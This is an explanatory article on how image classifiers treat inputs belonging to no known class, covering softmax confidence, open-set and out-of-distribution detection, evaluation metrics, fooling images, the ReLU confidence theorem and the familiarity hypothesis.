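# How AI models represent and handle inputs that fit no learned category

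## What it means for an input to fit no category

A classifier is a program that assigns every input one label from a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers choose the classes, collect labelled examples of each, and adjust the network until its labels match those of the examples. But new things keep appearing that fit no class on the list. Biologists describe new species every year, and companies sell new kinds of vehicle. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) mentions hoverboards, electric unicycles and roller skis, any of which a classifier of road vehicles may encounter without having trained on an example. Researchers study what models do with such inputs under several overlapping names, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

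In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Then they gave it photographs of dogs. The network had no correct output for a dog, since its only possible outputs were "aeroplane", "cat" and "truck", and its internal representations of dogs fell almost exactly where those of cats did.

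### From picture to percentages

The network turns pixels into numbers over a series of layers. The last layer before the class scores produces the feature vector, a list of activations that each measure, very roughly, how strongly some learned pattern is present in the picture. In a worked example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the vector has 16 numbers and the network has two classes, cats and automobiles. The feature vectors of the two classes were mixed together before training and formed two visible clusters afterwards. On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour belonged to their own class rose from about 62% to 78%. Training therefore shapes the features as well as the final decision, but only to separate the classes the network is trained on. Nothing in this training rewards a feature that would distinguish dogs from cats.

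Each class $k$ then has its own list of weights, $w_k$. Multiplying every feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the class's raw score, or logit: $\ell_k = w_k \cdot z$, where $z$ is the feature vector. A logit can be any number, including a negative one. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a dog produces logits of 2 for cat, 1 for truck and 0 for aeroplane. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 67% for cat, 24% for truck and 9% for aeroplane, and the output is "cat".

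The 67% measures only how well the picture matches "cat" compared with "truck" and "aeroplane". The percentages add up to 100 over these three classes, so no share is left for anything else. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) notes that softmax "by construction cannot return none of the known classes". The percentages also depend only on the gaps between the logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same result as 2, 1 and 0 or −8, −9 and −10. The 67% would therefore be the same whether the picture matched "cat" strongly or matched it weakly and the other two even more weakly.

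A closed-set classifier must assign every input to one of its known classes. Its design relies on the closed-set assumption, which is the term Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2024) use in *Managing the unknown in machine learning* for the assumption that every input the model receives in use belongs to a class in the training data. When this assumption holds, forcing the model to choose a known class does no harm.

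Database designers have faced the same problem, because a schema, the fixed plan of a database's tables and fields, limits what people can store. If the schema requires a class for every record, a naturalist with an unidentified beetle has to enter a wrong class, choose "other", or leave the beetle out.

### Four situations that look alike from outside

Someone who watches only the output may see a wrong label or a low top percentage in four quite different situations.

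When an input belongs to a new class, the correct label is not on the model's list. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) describes a practical example from BugID, a project that built a classifier for freshwater insects, which biologists count to judge the health of streams. The classifier covered the 54 classes that interested the US Environmental Protection Agency, with an accuracy of about 90%. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a field sample may also contain small rocks, leaves and rubbish. A simple estimate in 2011 found that, at the cut-off where the system was as likely to mistake a new class for a known one as the reverse, each mistake happened 20% of the time. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until someone dealt with the new classes.

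An ambiguous input has at least one correct label on the list, but the picture does not settle which. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind many of these experiments, contains many pictures that show objects from several of its classes at once. Li and colleagues found that networks were markedly less certain about these than about other ImageNet pictures, although both kinds come from the collection that supplied the training data. Engineers have long handled ambiguity with a reject option, which lets a classifier abstain when its top classes score too close together. This method does not carry over to new classes. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, explain that such a system abstains when it cannot decide between known classes, whereas a novel input can fall far from every boundary between those classes and get a confident label.

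In a degraded example, something has spoiled the picture but the object still belongs to a known class, so the correct label for a blurred car is still "car". *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a driving system that learned to recognise cars by day and then has to work at night. ImageNet-C, a standard test set, consists of ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion.

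Sometimes the picture is clear and the label exists, but people drew the boundary of the class badly. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) holds that a hot-dog detector's one class should ideally include both French and American hot dogs. If every training picture happened to show the American kind, the detector might well reject a French one, even though it belongs to the class by definition. In other cases, nobody has settled the definition. Until somebody decides whether a pickup is a truck, labeling one "truck" is neither right nor wrong. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) criticizes the field's own test sets for lacking a clear definition of what counts as a class.

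What follows is mainly about new classes. The other three cases matter because a detector for new classes will pick them up by mistake, and because they need different fixes. A new kind of insect should be added to the list of classes, but a blurred car calls for a cleaner lens or more blurred cars in the training data, and adding a "blurred car" class would make the list worse. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish these cases. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) shows a network trained on handwritten digits that is highly uncertain about some digits and quite certain about some pictures of clothing.

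### Known, unknown, near and far

A known class is one with labelled training examples, and a novel input is one whose correct label is not on the list. Some engineers also train the model on known unknowns, which are examples from outside the list that stand in for whatever novel inputs may come later. An experiment by Dhamija and colleagues used all three. The known classes were the ten handwritten digits, and the known unknowns were handwritten Latin letters. The novel inputs, which many papers call "unknown unknowns", were characters of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and the network met them only in the test. The weakness of stand-ins is that they are always a small sample of the endlessly many classes outside the list. Latin letters, for example, prepare a network far better for Devanagari than for a coffee stain.

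*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) adds a case that fits none of these neatly, the "unknown known class". The model has no training examples of such a class but does have a description of it, such as a list of attributes.

Novel inputs differ in how closely they resemble a category the model has learned. For a network with a cat class but no dog class, a dog is near novelty, while a Devanagari character would be far novelty. The same dog would be far novelty for a digit reader, so whether an input is near or far depends on the model's categories.

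Researchers also distinguish semantic shift, in which new classes appear, from covariate shift, in which old classes look different. For the driving system of Wang and colleagues, a bicycle is a semantic shift if the training data had no bicycles, and a familiar car at night is a covariate shift. If $X$ is the input and $Y$ is its label, covariate shift means that $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Wang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ while $P(X)$ stays the same, but this cannot be literally true of the bicycle, because the earlier inputs included no bicycles. The definition in the survey by Yang and colleagues fits better, because it says that $P(Y)$ changes and that $P(X)$ changes as a result.

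The two shifts usually call for opposite behaviour. A good driving system should still recognise cars after dark, but it should not give the bicycle any of its existing labels. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) therefore tests for both together, using new classes that the detector should catch and altered pictures of known classes that it should let through. But in high-risk work such as classifying medical images, a designer may want the model to reject any input that departs from its training data, even when it belongs to a known class.

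### Four neighbouring tasks

| Task | The question it tries to answer |
|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Does this input depart from what someone has defined as normal? |
| Open-set recognition | Which known class does this input belong to, or does it belong to none? |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Did this input come from a different distribution than the training data? |
| Open-world recognition | If this input belongs to no known class, what new class should the model now learn? |

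Anomaly detection treats all normal inputs as one group, so if cats and trucks are both normal, a detector can do the task perfectly without telling them apart. Open-set recognition requires a model to detect inputs from unknown classes and also tell the known classes apart. Open-world recognition also adds the new classes to the model.

The boundary between open-set recognition and OOD detection is unclear. Taken literally, OOD detection covers both familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, like the night-time car, and new classes, like the dog. In practice, most OOD researchers look for new classes, and according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), the two fields differ mainly in how they set up their benchmarks. Dietterich illustrates this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For an open-set test, researchers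 train a network on the digits 1 to 5 and then show it all ten. For an OOD test, they train it on all the digits and then mix in pictures from another collection, such as Fashion-MNIST, which shows clothing. The OOD test is usually easier because the two collections differ in overall image statistics as well as subject. It is also less realistic, since a machine that reads postal codes is unlikely to receive a photograph of a shirt.

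### AUROC and the false positive rate

Nearly every detector computes a rejection score for each input and compares it with a threshold. The score can be as simple as the top softmax probability, where a low value means the input is unfamiliar. The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known inputs that the detector accepts against the share of novel inputs that it accepts, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen known input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen novel one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

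If a model's top percentages are 90, 80 and 40 for three known inputs, and 70 and 30 for two novel ones, the known input has the higher percentage in five of the six possible pairs of one known and one novel input. The exception is 40 against 70. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. The false positive rate is the share of novel inputs that the detector wrongly accepts as known at a given threshold. In the example, a threshold low enough to accept all three known inputs also accepts the novel input at 70, so the false positive rate is 50%, even though the AUROC is 0.83. Papers commonly report the rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, written FPR@95. Li and colleagues measured 14 networks trained on ImageNet, using scores computed from the logits, and found an average FPR@95 of over 60%.

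Either number depends heavily on which novel inputs the tester chose. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grouped test images by how far their classes were from the known ones, and most detectors' AUROC was nearly 40% higher on the farthest group than on the nearest. The benchmark also matters. Using a ResNet-18 with the top softmax percentage as the score, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.934 on six OOD test sets and 0.889 on four open-set ones. This agrees with Dietterich's remark that the OOD kind is easier, though the open-set tests used separately trained networks, so the comparison is loose.

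Readers also need to check whether a paper counts known or novel inputs as positives. In the convention above, which the survey by Yang and colleagues follows, known inputs are the positives, so a false positive is a novel input that the detector accepted. Dietterich counts novel inputs as the positives, so his false alarm is a known input that the detector rejected, and his "95%" is the share of novel inputs caught. Switching conventions leaves the AUROC unchanged if the score is also reversed, but a false positive rate of 10% means something different in each.

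## Predicting what a classifier will say about a novel input

A closed-set classifier cannot output "none of these". The closest it can come is an even split, which is 33% each for three classes, and a program that takes the top class will still get one. Predicting the output for a novel input therefore means predicting which known class will score highest and how high its percentage will be. The top class is usually the one the input most resembles, as with the dogs that were placed among the cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

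The percentage is harder to predict, and older findings about it differ because they hold for different kinds of input. Some researchers found that networks label meaningless pictures with near certainty, while others found that networks are less confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones.

### How a gap becomes a high percentage

Because only the gaps between logits matter, one clear lead is enough for high confidence. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the first class 97.6%. Dividing the softmax formula through by its largest term shows how this works:

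$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(\ell_{\text{top}} - \ell_j)}}$$

Each other class adds a term to the denominator, and that term shrinks exponentially as the class's score falls further below the top score. The number of classes also matters. If 999 classes all score 5 below the top class, the top class gets a probability of only 13%, and reaching 90% would take a lead of about 9.1.

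The gaps between logits depend on the feature vector $z$. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, write each logit as $\|w_k\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_k$, where $\|z\|$ is the length of the feature vector and $\theta_k$ is the angle between it and class $k$'s weights. Doubling the length doubles every gap, so logits of 5, 1 and 0 become 10, 2 and 0, and the top percentage rises from 97.6% to 99.96%. Cutting the length to a tenth gives logits of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 and a top percentage of 44%. The angle matters because, if two classes' weights are equally long, a vector pointing midway between them gives both classes the same logit. A network will therefore be confident about any picture, whatever it shows, that produces a long feature vector pointing along one class's weights.

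### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for such pictures in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used AlexNet, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Their program made random changes to a population of pictures and, for each class, kept the picture that had received the highest percentage so far.

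With LeNet, the program needed fewer than 50 rounds to produce static that the network labelled as a digit with 99.99% confidence. With ImageNet, when the program changed pixels one by one, the median confidence was still only about 22% after 20,000 rounds, although pictures for 45 classes reached 99%. When it drew pictures from formulas that favour symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. These pictures often contained some feature of the class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white, but a person who didn't know the label would not have named either object.

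Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation was that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible pictures, including the enormous part that contains no training examples. The region for "starfish" may be far larger than the area real starfish occupy, and a picture well inside its boundaries gets a high percentage for "starfish".

Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding an extra class for fooling images. On ImageNet this worked fairly well, reducing the classifier's median confidence on newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. On digits it failed even after 15 rounds of retraining, when the extra class made up a quarter of the training set. They suspected that formula-drawn images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. An extra class may therefore help only against the kinds of unfamiliar input it includes.

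These experiments prove that a network can classify meaningless images with high confidence, and that an attacker who can see its confidence scores can find such images. They do not measure how often a camera would capture one by accident, because the program kept only pictures that raised the network's confidence.

### The ReLU confidence theorem

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that some overconfidence is built into ReLU networks, a common type of network that replaces negative activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For almost any input $x$ and any confidence below 100%, there is a multiplier $\alpha$ such that the network gives one class at least that confidence on $\alpha x$.

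The theorem has three conditions. The network must be piecewise linear, which allows ReLU and its close variants, convolutions, and average or max pooling. Inputs must be able to grow without limit. Within each linear piece, no two classes may have identical input weights, a condition that Hein and colleagues thought a normally trained network was very unlikely to break.

The proof follows the input outwards along a straight line:

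1. Each ReLU unit is either off, giving zero, or on, passing its input through. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$.
2. A network has finitely many units and so finitely many patterns. Each pattern applies in a convex region, which a straight line cannot leave and later re-enter.
3. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ therefore crosses finitely many regions and then stays in the last one for good.
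4. In that last region, the gap between the top class $k$ and any other class $j$ is $\alpha (v_k - v_j) \cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The first part grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the second stays fixed, so the gap grows without limit and the top percentage approaches 100%.

"Almost any" excludes the rare inputs for which two classes tie for the steepest growth. The confidence rises quickly. For example, if the gap between two classes grows by 0.1 for each unit of $\alpha$ and we ignore the fixed part, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 10$ (a gap of 1) and 99.995% at $\alpha = 100$ (a gap of 10).

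Real pictures break the second condition because pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply to them. Hein and colleagues acknowledged this and tested how much the maximum protects against high confidence on noise. They multiplied random noise until a network was 99.9% confident about it, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Even after they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range of pixel values, at least 98.7% of the resulting images got more than 95% confidence.

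Later work removes the unlimited growth. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the softmax and proves that, in a ReLU network, this class dominates the original ones as the input moves far from the training data. Many current networks also contain layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, in infinitely wide networks, a single such step keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input lies from the training data. But the theorem concerns networks that predict a number rather than a class, and a bound on the output does not guarantee low confidence. A network whose logits stay between 0 and 5 can still produce the 97.6% confidence of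 the earlier example.

### Lower confidence on ordinary novel inputs

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) recorded networks' top softmax probabilities on ready-made collections of inputs they had not been trained on. A CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 72% on photographs of scenes, and this probability separated the scenes from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.95. A digit classifier averaged 91% on random noise, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits mostly received even higher probabilities. The probabilities were misleading on their own but useful when compared with those for familiar inputs.

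Confidence was least effective at distinguishing novel inputs from familiar ones when the novel inputs resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on *Wall Street Journal* articles to label each word's part of speech. On tweets, its confidence averaged 81%, with an AUROC of 0.80. On weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper articles, its confidence averaged 93%, and the AUROC fell to 0.61.

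Hein and colleagues measured the same quantity on a wider range of inputs, including noise that they had deliberately altered to raise the confidence:

| Network trained on | Input | Average top percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | New examples of digits | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 82% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 65% |
| Handwritten digits | Grey photographs | 49% |
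| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 46% |
| Handwritten digits | Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New examples of the ten classes | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100, photographs of other classes | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Classrooms | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Random noise | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% |

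The digit reader's confidence falls steadily as the pictures look less like digits, but the photograph network's confidence is higher for noise than for classrooms. Confidence on noise also varies between digit readers. Hendrycks and Gimpel got 91%, while Hein and colleagues, who used a different network and generated the noise differently, got 46%. We can predict fairly safely that ordinary novel inputs will get lower percentages on average than known ones, but it is hard to predict how much lower.

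An average can also hide many confident mistakes. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports that standard networks still show a long tail of overconfident predictions on clearly unfamiliar inputs.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for why networks become less confident on novel inputs, even though nobody trained them on such inputs. As inputs become less familiar, a network's output drifts towards what they named the optimal constant solution. This is the single answer that would have given the lowest average error on the training data if the network had ignored its input. For an ordinary classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it is 10% for each.

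The researchers tested the idea on eight datasets of images and text, using convolutional networks and a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches of ImageNet objects, blurred faces, and product reviews by customers who were not in the training data. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant that the classifier could only guess, and 1 meant it separated the two perfectly. They then measured the distance between the network's outputs and the constant solution, and found that it shrank as the score rose.

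The pattern held for three loss functions (the formulas for error that training minimises): the usual loss for classification, squared error for networks that predict the reward of each possible action, and a loss for networks that predict a number together with a margin of uncertainty. With the third loss, the predicted uncertainty grew on unfamiliar inputs, which helped to rule out the simpler explanation that such inputs merely make every output smaller.

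Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the features. Each layer multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights, $W$, and adds a fixed list of numbers, the biases. Training shapes $W$ to respond to patterns in the training inputs. An unfamiliar input tends to produce features that lie partly in directions to which $W$ responds weakly, so the product is small. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further. By the last layers, the output comes mostly from the biases, which are the same for every input.

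This explains why the output approaches a constant. To identify that constant, Kang and colleagues calculated a trained network's output when the signal entering one of its last layers is exactly zero, and found that it was close to the optimal constant solution. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) offers the explanation that bias terms push a network towards that solution early in training.

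Kang and colleagues tested only shifts that kept the known labels, such as sketches of dogs that were still labeled as dogs, so their results do not directly cover new classes. Pearce and colleagues partly fill this gap, because their novel inputs came from different image collections. They too found that such inputs tend to produce shorter feature vectors, the effect that Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is based on, and that these vectors align less closely with any one class's weights.

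Poor alignment lowers confidence only if the class weights are well spread out. Pearce and colleagues showed this with a small network trained on three digits, using pictures of clothing as the novel inputs. They fixed the class weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy was about 99.5% each time, but the AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart, or when the network learned its own arrangement, which is usually close to even.

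The constant solution is not always cautious. If 95% of the payments in a training set are legitimate, the best constant guess is 95% "legitimate". A classifier will give the same answer for a new kind of fraud that leaves only the biases active, and so will appear confident that the payment is legitimate. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes a related point about networks that predict numbers: people are less likely to suspect a plausible value in the middle of the range than one that is obviously out of range.

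### Scaled, far and near inputs

Differences in the feature vectors that inputs produce explain most of the apparent contradiction. Scaling an input, or searching for one that raises the confidence, tends to produce a long vector that favours one class. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead a network, the altered digits produced longer feature vectors than the originals throughout the network, and the output moved away from the constant solution. Far novel inputs, such as clothing shown to a digit reader, usually produce short vectors that match no class well, and the classifier's confidence falls.

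Near novel inputs, which resemble a known class, are the ones that a network confidently assigns to that class. A dog has fur, ears and a muzzle, and if the network has learned to use these features to recognise cats, the dog produces a long vector pointing along the weights for "cat". The network can then give "cat" a probability of 95% without any error in the arithmetic. From diagnostic experiments on standard image collections, Pearce and colleagues concluded that this overlap between the features of novel and known inputs causes more of softmax's failures than extrapolation does. They also found less overlap in networks pretrained on other data.

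Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, measured the effect of overlap differently. They added random noise to the weights of a small convolutional network and recorded how much its outputs changed. The size of the change clearly separated known from novel inputs only when the new classes did not overlap with the known ones.

Training a classifier to be unsure about inputs very different from its training data does little to make it unsure about more similar ones. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including the variation they could find near each image that the network classified with the highest confidence. The digit classifier's average confidence dropped from 65% to 24% on images of clothing, but only from 82% to 75% on letters. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on ordinary noise dropped from 83% to 10%, the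 lowest possible value with ten classes, but its confidence on images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, stayed at 76%.

Most of these experiments used networks that are now old, and better ones might have solved the problem. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested eight networks in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, from the previous decade's ResNet-50 to recent ones such as EVA-02 and DINOv3. Their novel inputs were 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that had been mislabelled for years and show none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

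Each picture's score was the network's top softmax percentage, and the threshold accepted 95% of known pictures. At that threshold, the networks accepted between 70.5% (EVA-02) and 85.8% (ResNet-50) of these novel pictures. DINOv3 accepted 80.2%, despite having about 260 times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

The same tests show much more progress on far inputs than on the mislabelled pictures. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores on each network. With the best score for each case, ResNet-50 accepted 31.4% of a set of plant photographs unrelated to ImageNet's classes and 80.2% of the mislabelled pictures. EVA-02 accepted 1.2% and 65.0%, respectively.

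These 655 pictures are close to a worst case, since people had already checked each one and accepted it as a member of a known class. The rates measure how many pictures passed the threshold, not how confident the classifier was. The threshold excludes only the least confident 5% of known pictures, so a novel picture could pass with fairly modest confidence. Even so, a system that used this threshold would have given most of the pictures a known label.

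Part of the difficulty is that a percentage is a single number. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) studied a vision transformer whose feature vector has 768 dimensions. They showed that, at any given point, small movements in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave the top percentage essentially unchanged. This is true of any single score that varies smoothly with the features, and their experiments concerned errors on known classes rather than novel inputs. Still, it means that a dog's features could differ from a cat's in hundreds of ways without affecting the percentage.

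### Making abstention the default

Drift towards a constant output can be useful if that output leads to a safe action. An ordinary classifier doesn't provide this benefit, because even if its output drifts to 10% for each of ten classes, a program that takes the top class will still pick one. Kang and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, including abstaining. A correct label earned +1, a wrong label −4, and abstaining 0. The system then took the action with the highest predicted reward.

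With ten equally common classes, a blind guess is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

The network was trained with squared error, for which the best constant prediction is the average of the training targets. That average is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As an input becomes less familiar, the predictions move towards these values and abstaining becomes the best option, even though nobody has shown the network a novel input or set a threshold.

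On familiar inputs, the same rewards favor giving a label only when it is very likely to be right. A label with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p - 4(1 - p)$, or $5p - 4$, which is above zero only when $p$ exceeds 80%. A designer can change this threshold by changing the penalty for a wrong label. A penalty of −9, for instance, raises it to 90%.

Kang and colleagues compared this system with an ordinary classifier on four image datasets. The two earned similar rewards on familiar data. As the inputs became less familiar, the reward-based system abstained more often but the classifier did not, so the gap between their rewards widened. The system also came fairly close to an ideal version that chose its threshold with access to the unfamiliar data. Kang and colleagues expected that other methods would beat it.

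The design can fail when one class is very common. If a class makes up 90% of the training data, always guessing it earns $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$ on average, more than abstaining would, so the constant solution is to guess that class. Under these rewards, abstaining is the default only if no class exceeds 80% of the training data.

The drift sometimes does not happen. Kang and colleagues did not find it for digits they had altered to mislead a network. They found another exception in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding scattered bright and dark specks moved them away, towards older ages. They guessed that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

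The design also fails on novel inputs that closely resemble a learned category, for much the same reason. If a dog's features coincide with those of a cat, the predicted reward for answering "cat" is close to +1, so the system does not abstain.

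## Checking whether the learned features register what is new

A rejection score computed from the feature vector can use only the information in that vector. If a dog and a cat produce the same vector, they also get the same logits, probabilities and distance from the training data, so no such score can separate them. It therefore makes sense to examine how novel inputs affect the features before comparing scores.

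Suppose a network trained on images of cats, trucks and aeroplanes receives an image of a deer. The antlers might activate a feature that cats don't, so that the feature vector contains a sign of something new. Or the antlers might activate no features, and the only sign of the deer would be that some of the usual cat features are weak.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis holds that successful novelty detectors for image classifiers respond to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. Training produces features that help distinguish the known classes, such as fur or wheels, so an antler feature would not help a network that never had to recognise deer. A deer gets a lower top logit than a cat would because it activates fewer of the features that count towards "cat".

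This matters most when a picture contains two objects. If a hoverboard lies next to a car, the car still activates all its usual features and the top logit is high. The hoverboard doesn't lower that logit, so the detector accepts the picture.

To test the idea, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on some of the CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features each picture activated strongly. The average was about 10 for known classes and about 6 for novel ones. This is consistent with other researchers' earlier finding that unfamiliar inputs produce short feature vectors. *DAVIS* (2026) also reported that known inputs consistently produce higher activation statistics than novel ones.

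A count does not show whether the missing activations belong to the object or to its surroundings. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight classes of PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and held out seven others. They also made copies of the pictures with the main object blurred. They divided the features into four types, according to whether a feature has a positive or negative weight for a class and whether it responds to the presence or absence of something in the picture.

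For one novel picture, features that respond to presence and have positive weights accounted for 6.23 of the 7.53 drop in the top logit, or about 83%. These are the class's familiar features, which the novel object activated only weakly. If the new content had counted as evidence against the class, features with negative weights should have caused much more of the drop. Dietterich and Guyer repeated the calculation for all 857 novel pictures and concluded that their experiments strongly supported the hypothesis.

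Novel inputs produce shorter feature vectors than known ones in some networks but longer ones in others, as Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSTARR*. An earlier method, PostMax, relies on novel inputs having longer vectors, because it divides the top logit by the vector's length. A long vector means that the novel input activates something, so in those networks the absence of familiar features cannot fully explain how they respond to it.

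### Three predictions and their results

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested each of them.

They expected the top logit to be a better score than Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the average vector of the nearest class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. The top logit uses only the features that matter for the class in question, whereas Mahalanobis distance uses the same weighting of all features for every class. The AUROCs came out as follows:

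| Known and novel classes | Top logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 novel | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 novel | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette, 6 known and 4 novel | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 easier novel | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 harder novel | 0.732 | 0.515 |

The prediction was right, but the result is only moderate evidence for the hypothesis. Mahalanobis distance would also do badly if the features contained signs of novelty but hundreds of irrelevant features masked them.

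They also predicted that hiding part of a known object would make it look novel, because this removes familiar features. They used the blurred PASCAL pictures as an extreme case. With sharp pictures, the AUROC for telling known classes from novel ones was 0.67. It fell to 0.54, close to guessing, when they blurred the known objects and left the novel ones sharp. A detector of this kind will therefore raise false alarms about a car half hidden behind a bus.

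Their last prediction was that training on additional classes would help, even if the system never needs to recognise them. They picked 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and 10 as novel, and used the other 80 as auxiliary classes. Training a network on the 10 known classes alone gave an AUROC of 0.757, and adding the 80 auxiliary classes raised it to 0.886, although the score still used only the logits of the 10 known classes. This is probably the most useful result in the paper for somebody building a system, since labelled pictures of irrelevant classes are often easy to get.

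The auxiliary classes made many features more specialised. Every feature was active on at least 20% of the known pictures after ordinary training, but five were active on 2% or fewer after auxiliary training. Novel pictures still activated fewer features than known ones, so the network had learned better features for familiar content but had not learned to detect new features. Mahalanobis distance still performed poorly, at 0.588.

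Dietterich and Guyer suspect that the limitation comes from learning features on data that lacks the novel classes. They compare it with a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The cats were later almost blind to lines in the other direction. For pictures that contain both a known and a novel object, Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one. They also suggest training a detector for "interesting" regions of any kind, so that a region that looks like an object but activates few features would raise an alarm.

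### Differences that the labels do not require

Li and colleagues argue more generally that training rewards only features that separate the known classes, so it doesn't push a network with no dog class to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. When they showed dogs to their network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

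A network can mistake a novel input for a learned category even when people would not call the two similar. In one experiment, a small network, LeNet-5, was trained to tell automobiles from trucks. It confidently labelled dogs as trucks, and the spread of its confidence on dogs was almost the same as on real trucks. The features that separated trucks from automobiles happened to respond to dogs too.

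In these small examples, the vector may lack the necessary information, but in a larger network the information may be there and the score may not reflect it. To tell these cases apart, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier, on the feature vectors of both known and novel pictures. A real detector can't be trained this way because nobody has the novel inputs in advance. The researchers used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The novel pictures came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects from other classes; Textures; and iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals.

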